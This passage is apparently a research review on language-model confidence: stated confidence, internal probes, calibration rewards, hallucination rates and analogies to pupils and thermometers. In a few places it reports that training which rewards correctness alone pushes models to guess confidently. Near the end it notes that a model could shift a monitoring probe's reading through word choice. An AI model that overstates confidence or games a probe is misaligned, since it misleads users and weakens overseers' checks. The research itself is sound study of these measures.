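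Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied two 3-billion-parameter models. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a block that processes each position separately. They collected wrong answers that the models had rated highly, replaced each with the correct answer, and kept the cases where confidence fell sharply. They then traced which components accounted for the fall.

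In both models, the components that mattered most were mainly in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same across three sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 1% of the total, reduced the models' preference for high ratings over low ones by 74% to 79%.

A control experiment on Qwen2.5-3B tested whether the effect of replacing the model's answer depends on the replacement being correct. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the model answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with "politician", which is correct, and in other runs with "political leader", "priest" and "board game". Averaged over many such questions, all four kinds of replacement, including the correct one, reduced the preference for high ratings by similar amounts and mostly involved the same components. These components seem to respond to whether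 an answer is the model's own, not whether it is correct.

This resembles readiness to stand by an answer, but how the cases were selected limits what we can conclude about the model as a whole. When Zhao and colleagues analysed cases in which the correct answer *raised* confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different, so other parts of the model may respond to correctness.

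Steering the first set of components reduced Llama-3.2-3B's calibration error on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.020. Ordinary recalibration reduced it to 0.008 and also beat steering in the other three comparisons. Much of the overconfidence was therefore regular enough to correct without changing the model's internals, as one would expect if the model habitually gives high numbers.

As steering grew from moderate to strong, the calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and it gets worse when confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. The ratings probably moved closer to the model's overall accuracy but became less useful for finding errors, as with Tom's constant 70%.

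### Asking can change the state

Asking for a rating may also disturb the state it is meant to describe. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this in *Don't Ask* with ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They did not study confidence, so their results show what can go wrong with numerical self-reports in general.

They trained probes for these four qualities in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, then applied them during conversations, before and after asking the model for a rating. The ratings were weakly related to the probe readings taken before the question and more strongly related to those taken after it. The question moved the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. An unrelated question, about the length of the model's last response, moved them just as much.

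Steering along the probes changed the ratings by about one to two points on a ten-point scale, which suggests that the models used information of this kind. But they did not use it selectively, since a rating was most closely related to the probe for the same quality in only 9 of 32 cases. Larger models were no better at reporting the specific quality they were asked about or its state before the question. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the later reading might partly reflect the number the model was about to give.

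These results are compatible with the confidence signal at the line break. A later question cannot change hidden states at earlier positions, but it can affect how the model uses them. Anyone checking stated confidence against a probe should therefore apply the probe at a position before the request for a rating.

### Which reading fits best

The intervention results fit a mixture of the three readings better than any one alone. A signal forms with the answer and influences the rating, so the rating is not merely a habit. Habit probably contributes, though, because the ratings are systematically too high and a direction derived from prompts that encourage a confident tone can raise or lower them. What the signal represents is less clear, because readiness to stand by an answer and a mistaken belief that it is right would produce almost the same results.

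To separate a model's readiness to give an answer from its estimate that the answer is right, a researcher could tell it, before it rates the answer, that a wrong answer would cause serious harm. Its readiness should fall, but the probability that the answer is right stays the same. If stated confidence falls too, it at least partly measures readiness. Kumaran varied the caution in the second prompt, but the models had given their ratings without seeing that prompt, so the caution could not have affected the ratings.

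The evidence from interventions comes from open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters, mostly giving short answers without written reasoning. Kumaran also found the link between stated confidence and later choices in GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and other large models, but did not examine hidden states in those experiments. Even successive versions of one model can differ. Kumaran ran a steering test on Gemma 4 but not on Gemma 3, because Gemma 3's directions for stated confidence and token probability were too closely aligned, with a cosine of about 0.80.

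## How training changes stated confidence and internal signals

Nobody trains people's pupils to look certain, but the training that shapes a language model's answers also shapes its stated confidence and the hidden states that a probe reads. Developers change both further in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Instruction-tuned models' stated confidence matches their accuracy less closely than base models' does, and some model components inflate confidence ratings, but neither finding shows which part of the training is responsible. The way developers reward answers is one likely cause.

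### Why guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. When developers train models to reason, the usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance the same score as an error.

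Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model's best answer has a 20% chance of being right, giving it earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know", as it would with any chance above zero. Stated confidence does not affect the score, so the model is not rewarded for saying 20% instead of 95%.

If a wrong answer loses a point, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. A guess with a 20% chance of being right now loses 0.6 points on average, and answering beats "I don't know" only when p is above 50%.

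### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, uses this scoring in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm argues that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the companies training them, to attempt every question. It also reports a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

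Leading models differ widely on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort had a rate of 59% in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

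A low rate is not enough to make a model useful. In the firm's results, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B has a rate of 1%, which a model can achieve by declining nearly everything it doesn't know, however little it knows. The table uses the October scores for a fuller comparison, showing what would happen on 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy is worked out from its overall score of 48 and its rate of 50%.

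| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets the most questions right, but about one in five of the answers it gives is wrong, compared with one in 25 for Argon. Their overall scores are nearly equal (48 and 46) because a right answer adds as much to the score as a wrong one subtracts. Someone who would be badly harmed by a wrong answer would prefer Argon.

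The rates also depend on the version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon a month earlier, before the firm updated the questions.

These figures measure how willing models are to answer, not the confidence they state. The firm also does not report how the companies trained the models, so the differences can't be attributed to rewards alone. But a model can know a lot without having a high rate. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%, and it got ten more questions in 100 right than Argon and only about seven fewer than Claude Opus 5.5.

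### A reward for honest confidence

A penalty for errors can teach a model when to answer, but not what confidence to state. Damani and colleagues score the stated confidence as well, in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between its stated confidence q and that outcome. The squared gap is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

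p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

= p² − (q − p)²

The model's average reward for an answer is highest when its stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being correct. That maximum rises with the chance of being correct, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For example, if an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, stating 70% confidence gives an average reward of 0.49, and stating 100% gives 0.40.

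The reward must include a point for a right answer. If it were the Brier score alone, a model could score perfectly by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, encourage this.

Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic penalty used to fit probes would again let a model score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, because that penalty can exceed the one point awarded for a correct answer. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while the deliberately wrong answer would earn 0. Damani and colleagues show that other scoring rules that favour honest confidence can replace the Brier score, provided that they also limit the penalty.

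### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, analysed its uncertainty and stated its confidence. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and maths.

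They also trained a version with the usual reward for correctness alone, and fitted a probe to its hidden states.

| Confidence signal | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated, after correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
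| Probe, after correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training for correctness alone, the model was wrong on 37% of the familiar questions, its calibration error was 0.37, and its AUROC was at chance. A model that always stated nearly 100% confidence would produce the same figures. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.53 only because the model got more answers right. On the unfamiliar questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the calibration error rose.

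RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. RLCR is the strongest case for improving a model's report instead of bypassing it. The trained report beat the probe on both calibration and discrimination, and a user can read it without access to the model's internals. On unfamiliar questions, the report also did better than a second language model of the same size trained to judge the answers, which had an AUROC of 0.58.

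The comparison is a little unfair to probes, because this one used only the final layer, and middle layers sometimes contain more information about correctness. The advantage was also smaller when the researchers trained on maths. RLCR reduced the calibration error on maths from 0.26 to 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.65 for the probe and 0.78 for the second language model.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the analysis of uncertainty. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

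On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR models remained poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.21 after training on HotpotQA and 0.25 after training on maths. Their confidence in conflicting answers to the same question also added up to more than 100%, as it would if a model answered Rome with 80% confidence on one attempt and New York with 70% on another. The excess was smaller than for the model trained only on correctness, and on HotpotQA the totals stayed close to 100%.

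### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

In RLCR, a single reward affects the whole response, including the reasoning. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that this creates a conflict when a model is overconfident, because changes that would make it more accurate tend to make its calibration worse, and vice versa. Their method, DCPO, applies a reward for correctness to the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward to the tokens that state the confidence, based on how close that confidence is to a target.

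The target combines the model's success rate across eight attempts at the problem with the result of the particular attempt being scored. If six of the eight succeed and the researchers weight both parts equally, the target is 87.5% for a right attempt and 37.5% for a wrong one. The success rate makes the target less dependent on luck, while the individual result encourages the model to tell its good attempts from its bad ones.

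Ma and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B on maths problems. Averaged over five test sets, DCPO training gave an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR, so DCPO's main advantage was in accuracy.

It is less clear that RLCR made the model worse at maths. The model trained only on correctness scored 60.4% in one set of runs, but in the runs that measured its stated confidence it scored 57.4%, less than one point above RLCR. Compared with that second result, RLCR did better on three of the five test sets and worse on the other two, which have only 30 problems each. The evidence that RLCR hurt performance is stronger in programming, where it averaged 48.2%, compared with 51.4% for the correctness reward and 51.5% for DCPO.

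DCPO also has a theoretical weakness. Its proof that honest confidence is optimal assumes a rule like the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between confidence and target, but the method penalises the absolute gap. As a result, a model that cannot tell its right attempts from its wrong ones does best by always stating the more common target. In the example, it would state 87.5% although it is right 75% of the time. The low calibration error suggests this does limited harm in practice.

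In the main experiments, Ma and colleagues trained and tested models on the same subject, either maths or programming, so these results do not show whether DCPO helps with unfamiliar subjects. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes a later method that trains on the confidence levels the model states during its reasoning as well as the final one.

Even good calibration training can leave useful information in the hidden states, so a developer could improve a model's stated confidence and still gain something from a probe. Sarfati and colleagues used the DCPO recipe to train the model in their competition maths test, where a probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than any of the alternatives. That result limits what we can conclude from the comparison by Damani and colleagues, because their probe read a model without calibration training.

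### Teaching a small model how often it is right

Developers can also train a model on examples of the confidence it should have stated. Cacioli (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, after preregistering the plan and the criteria for success. Before this training, the model gave its maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions but got only 57.2% right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554.

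Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 training questions ten times each and turned the number of right answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The paper calls this self-consistency, but it requires an answer key. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, it would be consistent and still get a target of 5%. The method could therefore teach a model to doubt errors it always repeats, even though asking the same question again would not reveal them.

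The registered version failed. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was right. This removed nearly all the low-confidence targets, so the model learned to state high confidence whatever the question. The AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy to 49.6%, and the registered plan required stopping.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at chance (0.501), so the improvement depended on matching the targets to the questions. But this version was not part of the original plan, and it was tested on only one model with one training run.

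The rescued model also stated almost only two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |

The two levels separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but both are about 17 or 18 percentage points too extreme, probably because the model had got 85% of the training questions right either every time or never. Accuracy on new questions again fell after training, to 49.7%. The wrong answers in the second version are unlikely to be the main cause, since accuracy fell by nearly the same amount in the registered version, which contained only right answers.

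Cacioli describes the rescue as losing about 22.5% of the original signal, based on an AUROC of 0.774 for the trained report and 0.999 for repeated sampling. That understates the loss, because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The trained report is 0.274 above chance and repeated sampling is 0.499 above, so about 45% of the advantage disappeared. The 0.999 is also an unrealistic standard, because it comes from counting right answers, and anyone who can do that does not need a confidence signal.

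A probe on the untrained model is a better comparison. On the same trivia questions, it scored 0.805 at the last layer and 0.837 at a middle layer, both higher than the trained model's self-report. The self-report has the advantage that users can read it, but training for it changed the model's answers as well as its confidence, so the probe and the self-report were scored on partly different answers.

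On a multiple-choice test not used in training, the AUROC of stated confidence rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the trained model also wrote its answers in a different format, and software could read only 66 of the control model's 498 answers. Cacioli therefore says the accuracy gain needs replication.

### Whether a probe survives further training

A probe may stop working if the model is trained further, because training changes the model's weights but not the probe's. The information might move to a different direction in the hidden states, where a new probe could find it but the old one could not. The information might also become weaker, in which case refitting the probe would not fully restore its accuracy.

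To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher would fit one probe before further training and another after it, then compare both on the trained model using the same labelled answers, leaving the first probe unchanged. The training studies described here did not do this. Damani and colleagues fitted their probe after training, and Cacioli fitted his before training and scored it only on the untrained model.

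Ma and colleagues claim that training for correctness "significantly distorts the model's internal representation". Their evidence is that a classifier they added afterwards performed poorly, with an AUROC of 0.642 on one set of competition problems, compared with 0.914 for DCPO's stated confidence. But the classifier used statistics about the generated tokens, not the model's hidden states, so its poor performance is weak evidence about what a probe of those states could have found.

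The same study gives better evidence that training affects token probabilities, another implicit signal. On maths problems, training for correctness reduced their average AUROC from 0.796 to 0.749. This reward is highest when a model always gives the right answer, so training keeps shifting probability onto whatever tends to succeed. The model's average confidence on one test set rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, which left a narrower range for separating safe answers from doubtful ones.

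New probes do about as well on differently trained models, but this does not establish that hidden states are stable. Sarfati and colleagues caution against this reading of their own maths results. The questions used to fit the probes overlapped with those used to train one of the models, which could have made the probes look more alike than they would on fresh material. A new probe's success also doesn't show whether the old one would have worked.

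Once training reduces a model's mistakes, a larger share of an old probe's flags will be false alarms, even if the probe is as accurate as before. Rewarding the model for producing a particular probe reading can also make that reading a less reliable sign of what it originally indicated. A developer who relies on a probe should therefore test it on newly labelled answers after every round of training, and refit it or choose a new threshold if its performance has changed.

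## Where the comparison between pupil and model holds and where it fails

Psychologists have been measuring the same organ since the 1960s, but developers have to retest a probe after every round of training. How much such differences matter depends on what the pupil experiments are supposed to show about models.

### The argument from pupils to models

When people heard ambiguous Shepard tones, their pupil responses reflected the ambiguity but their confidence ratings did not. A language model can also report its confidence, and it has measurable internal quantities that vary with its uncertainty. If those quantities, like the pupil responses, carry information missing from the reports, comparing the two should expose some of the inaccurate reports.

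For finding wrong answers, the key premise is an inequality. If R is the stated confidence and S the implicit signal, then for at least some values

P(wrong | R, S) ≠ P(wrong | R)

The signal adds to what the model reports only if, among answers with the same stated confidence, the error rate varies with the signal. Suppose a model gives 200 answers at 95% confidence and 21 are wrong. If the signal is high on 50 of them, and 15 of those are wrong, the error rate is 30% in that group and 4% among the other 150. The signal can be useful even if it is less accurate overall than the model's self-report.

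The inequality doesn't refer to brains, arousal or awareness, so the argument holds despite most of the differences between a pupil and a hidden state. But experiments on people can't show that a particular model satisfies the inequality. The evidence from models is mixed. Probes ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did in two general-purpose models, but worse in a model trained to report its confidence well. Neither comparison quite tests the premise, because testing it would require looking at answers with equal stated confidence.

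### How researchers choose the signal

A pupil response is a single number, and psychologists were using it long before Urai and colleagues compared it with a model of uncertainty. Researchers still had some freedom to choose when to measure it. In the experiment by Colizoli and colleagues, the main effect was significant in one time window and narrowly missed significance in another.

A probe is far more likely to find a correlation by chance than a single measurement such as pupil size. Suppose a hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, all unrelated to whether the answer is right. Over 300 answers, each number's correlation with correctness will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√300, or 0.058. If the numbers vary independently, the largest of the 4,096 correlations will typically be about 0.2. A single measurement chosen in advance would reach 0.2 by chance only about once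 in 2,000 experiments.

Testing the probe on new answers removes this advantage, because chance correlations rarely recur. The layer and other settings should also be chosen on data kept out of the test. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), for example, chose its settings on questions that it did not use for the evaluation.

Testing a probe on new answers is less useful for detecting shortcuts such as question difficulty, because those shortcuts usually work on the new answers too. Light, effort and noise also confound pupil size, but they do so in much the same way in every experiment, so psychologists have catalogued them and learned to control them. A probe's confounds depend on its training labels, so researchers have to look for them again with each new set of labels.

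### Uncertainty and correctness as targets

Urai and colleagues compared pupil size with a model of the observer's own uncertainty. Most researchers train probes to predict whether an answer is right, which is different from uncertainty. A perfect correctness probe would flag Mira's wrong answer about New York, although she reported her confidence honestly, and pass Tom's right answer, although he misreported his confidence.

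The closest counterpart to the tone experiments is the probe that Ghosh and colleagues trained to predict whether a model's ten answers to a question would vary, since the tone researchers also measured uncertainty by how much answers varied. The probe was also useful for finding errors, with a resolution about 1.6 times that of stated confidence but below that of agreement among the answers.

In the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, the hidden state just before the answer also contained more information about the model's confidence than about its accuracy. It predicted both stated confidence and token probability well beyond what either measure could predict of the other. The researchers describe both measures as "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state. A probe on that state might reveal misreported confidence but miss many wrong answers.

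### Shared anatomy

A pupil result from 27 people gives some reason to expect the same in another person, because nearly everyone has the same iris muscles, controlled by the same brainstem nuclei. But the size of the pupil response varies between people, and the link between dilation and confidence can reverse from one task to another.

Models have no common anatomy of this kind. Two of them can give identical answers while storing the same information in different directions. Suppose one model multiplies its last hidden state h by a matrix W to get its scores. Another model could have the hidden state Rh, where R is a fixed rotation, and use WR⁻¹ in place of W:

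(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh

Two models can produce the same scores even when the hidden state is h in the first and Rh in the second. A probe with weights w would then compute w · h in the first model and w · Rh in the second, which is generally a different quantity, so researchers have to fit a new probe to each model. Broader findings can still carry over. For example, the confidence signal that forms at the line break in Gemma also appeared in Qwen.

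Copies of a model with the same weights compute the same hidden states from the same text, apart from small rounding differences, so a developer can validate a probe once and use it on every copy. People differ more from one another, so a psychologist would need new measurements from each person to set a threshold for pupil size.

### How closely models resemble people

Steyvers and Peters compare metacognition in people and language models and find that both tend to be overconfident. In one comparison, people's and models' confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The psychologist Asher Koriat proposed in 2012 that people feel surer when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. This resembles estimating a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question repeatedly and checking whether its answers agree.

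However, different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. On the usual account, people form a "second-order representation", a separate assessment of the processing that led to their answer. Steyvers and Peters suggest that a model may not do this unless a prompt asks for it. Gemma forms a confidence signal before any request for a rating, which weakens that contrast but doesn't remove it, since the signal could reflect readiness to stand by an answer.

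*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are uncertain about the same questions as people. The researchers used 15 base models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version of each. The models answered multiple-choice questions that people had already answered: 421 on general knowledge, 504 on reading comprehension and 8,724 on matters of opinion, such as what might protect you from the sun at the beach. The researchers measured people's uncertainty by the entropy of the group's answers and, for general knowledge, also by average response time. They calculated the models' uncertainty from token probabilities in several ways.

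On general-knowledge questions, the models' uncertainty correlated weakly to moderately with the entropy of people's answers, but this correlation almost vanished when the models answered in their own words. The correlation was very weak for opinion questions, and for reading comprehension it appeared in only some models. Larger models were no more like people than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models were less like people than their base versions.

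The hidden states matched people's uncertainty more closely than measures based on token probabilities did. At each layer, Moore and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict people's uncertainty from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In Gemma 2 9B, the best layer's predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the entropy of people's answers, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on token probabilities.

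This fits the argument from pupils, since the hidden states contained information that the output measures missed. But the comparison gave the hidden states an advantage, because the researchers fitted the regression to human data and didn't adjust the token probabilities in the same way. The regression may also have learned to recognise hard questions. And the entropy of a group's answers doesn't measure any individual's doubt. If half the group is certain that Rome lies further north and the other half is certain that New York does, the entropy is 1 bit although nobody is unsure. Response time is closer to an individual's uncertainty, and the hidden states generally predicted it less well.

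Moore and colleagues also conclude that the models tend to be better calibrated than people. On the general-knowledge questions, every model had a calibration error of roughly 0.1 or less on at least one measure, while people's average error was 0.21 to 0.23. But they inferred people's confidence from group entropy and response times, not from ratings. They also calculated the human error question by question instead of in bins, which never gives a smaller error than binning the same data.

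An internal check doesn't require a model to be uncertain about the same questions as people. If the model is uncertain where users don't expect it to be, their intuition about which answers to distrust will be less reliable, and the check will be more useful.

### Control over the signal

People can't widen their pupils directly, but they can learn to do it by changing their state of mind. In *Self-regulating arousal via pupil-based biofeedback*, Meissner, Bächinger and colleagues (2023) trained people to control their pupil size over three days. Participants imagined frightening or joyful situations to widen their pupils, and imagined being somewhere safe and concentrated on their breathing to narrow them. A circle on the screen grew and shrank with the pupil. A control group used the same strategies while watching the circle from someone else's session.

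With 27 people in each group, those who saw their own pupil size gained more control over it, and they kept this control when the researchers removed the feedback. In a brain scanner, trained participants had more activity in the locus coeruleus when widening their pupils than when narrowing them, so they were apparently regulating their arousal and not just their eyes. In a follow-up study, *Pupil-based arousal self-regulation*, trained participants' pupils responded more strongly to sounds when they were trying to widen or narrow them than when they were doing neither, possibly because trying took effort. Someone trying to suppress a pupil response might therefore enlarge it.

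A model's hidden states are much more open to outside influence than the pupil is, because training changes them, though it doesn't always make uncertainty harder to read. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained probes on 16 sets of questions to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Using the best layer for each set, the probes were right an average of 69% of the time for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 73% for the instruction-tuned version. For Qwen3-14B, the average was 72% for both versions.

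A model might also change its hidden states during a conversation, without further training. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) tested this with an adapted form of neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. It reported that models could control their internal states using only examples in the prompt. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) objects that such experiments did not ensure "privileged access", because a model could have succeeded without information available only to it. For example, if an internal measure rises with the cheerfulness of a text, a model could raise it by writing cheerfully.

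That is a good reason to doubt that the models were monitoring themselves. It is less reassuring for anyone who relies on a probe, because a model that can shift the probe's reading through its choice of words doesn't need to monitor its hidden states to do so.

### Access to the inside

The comparison with pupils makes models look harder to study than they are. A pupil response is a single, delayed by-product of brain activity, whereas anyone with a model's weights can read the hidden states at every layer, without the scanner noise that limited Geurts and colleagues' decoding of visual cortex.

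A researcher can also rerun the model with one word changed, or alter a hidden state to see whether the stated confidence changes too. The white noise that widened people's pupils was a far less precise intervention, because noise affects much more than the pupil.

Intervention is important for deciding whether an instrument is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* quotes a definition by Denny Borsboom, who studies psychological measurement: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the result. Steering experiments can show that something in the hidden states causes changes in a confidence rating, but not that it is uncertainty.

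### The thermometer problem

Early attempts to measure temperature had a similar problem. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book of the same name by the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang, quotes his complaint.

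Chang calls it the problem of nomic measurement. We want to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but can observe only Y, such as the height of a liquid in a tube. To get from one to the other, we need a law X = f(Y). But testing that law would require knowing X already. Thermometers with different liquids agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had fixed the scale, but not in between, as figures in NYU's notes illustrate:

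| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| 25 °C | 22 °C | 5 °C |
| 50 °C | 44 °C | 26 °C |
| 75 °C | 70 °C | 57 °C |
| 100 °C | 100 °C | 100 °C |

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water and calculating how warm the mixture should be. On a scale where water boils at 80 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6 when the calculated temperature was 40, while the alcohol thermometer read 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. Mercury came closest, but the calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, which John Dalton, among others, rejected.

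In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. This test assumes little more than that an object has one temperature at a time. Mercury thermometers failed it because two made from different kinds of glass read 360.5 and 354 °C when an air thermometer read 350 °C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees. This was good evidence for air thermometers but not proof, because two types of thermometer could each pass the test and still disagree.

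Stated confidence did badly on a comparable test. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. They decided in advance that each pair of measures should have a correlation of at least 0.60, but the actual correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The test may be a little harsh, since about 87% of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher, which left little variation to compare, and a choice to pass depends on caution as well as confidence. Still, correlations this low make it hard to treat the three answers as measures of the same thing.

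The thermometer problem applies to a probe for the model's own uncertainty, but not to a correctness probe, because anyone with an answer key can check whether an answer is right. Researchers could calibrate the uncertainty probe at fixed points by asking the model about the toss of a fair coin, where its confidence should be 50%, and about a simple sum, where it should be close to 100%. But the probe could still be wrong between those points, just as mercury and water thermometers agreed at both ends of the scale and differed by 24 degrees in the middle.

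Chang's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is "epistemic iteration". People began with rough sensations of hot and cold, built instruments that mostly agreed with those sensations, and then used the instruments to correct them. Better instruments made better theories possible, which in turn led to better instruments. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that tests of human senses, such as smell, face the same problem and can improve in the same way. Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, makes a related argument against sceptics who say that nobody can calibrate a method for detecting consciousness.

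For models, this would mean starting with stated confidence and repeated sampling, building probes that mostly agree with them, and then investigating the disagreements. The process depends on the measures becoming more consistent over time. Josiah Wedgwood's clay thermometer for very hot furnaces lost out to rival methods. According to NYU's notes, each rival was as poorly established as his, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Confidence measures for language models do not yet agree in this way.

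### Whether there is one uncertainty to measure

The measures might never converge if a model has no single internal uncertainty. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences, meaning degrees of belief that help to explain behaviour. Even if models do have them, current methods might not detect them. Raising the temperature setting, for example, makes a model's answers vary more but presumably leaves its beliefs unchanged. Keeling and Street accept that researchers could avoid this distortion by sampling at the temperature used in training, but they see no established reason why the spread of answers should then match a degree of belief.

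They are also cautious about evidence from hidden states. A probe that predicts whether statements are true may not be reading beliefs, because it would work just as well if the model had something like desires that happened to be stronger for true statements.

Experiments by Cohen and colleagues support a different sceptical claim, that models have several kinds of uncertainty. Probes trained on different sets of questions mostly pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, and a probe trained on one set often performed close to chance on another. Three sets of maths problems were an exception, since a probe trained on any one of them worked on the other two.

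The angle between two probes is weak evidence of what a model stores, unless there are limits on how long the probe and feature vectors can be. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction in which a model stores a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction of a probe that reads it. For example, suppose a model stores a feature x along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature y along (10, −1). The hidden state is then (x + 10y, −y). A probe with weights (1, 10) computes x + 10y − 10y = x, although its direction is 84 degrees away from (1, 0).

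The failure to transfer is better evidence, but it has another possible explanation. Cohen and colleagues trained their probes to predict errors, and a model may get trivia wrong because it lacks a fact and programming wrong because it loses track of a step. The probes might have found several causes of error rather than several kinds of uncertainty. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats uniformity across subjects as a requirement for a single representation of belief, but also as a matter of degree, and expects actual models to be partly uniform.

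People may not have a single uncertainty either. Steyvers and Peters note that perception and memory seem to share some of the processes behind human confidence, while other processes may be specific to each. Psychologists found pupil size useful without knowing whether people have one uncertainty or several.

A signal can help to check a model without being the only one. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* shows that steering a model along certain internal directions changes its judgements of how ambiguous a question is. That is enough for the paper's purposes, and it does not claim to have found the only representation of ambiguity. *U-Space* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty in a model's hidden states, then combines these signals with a measure based on token probabilities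 into one score. Economists similarly combine income, health and schooling into an index of poverty, which can be useful even if poverty is not a single quantity.

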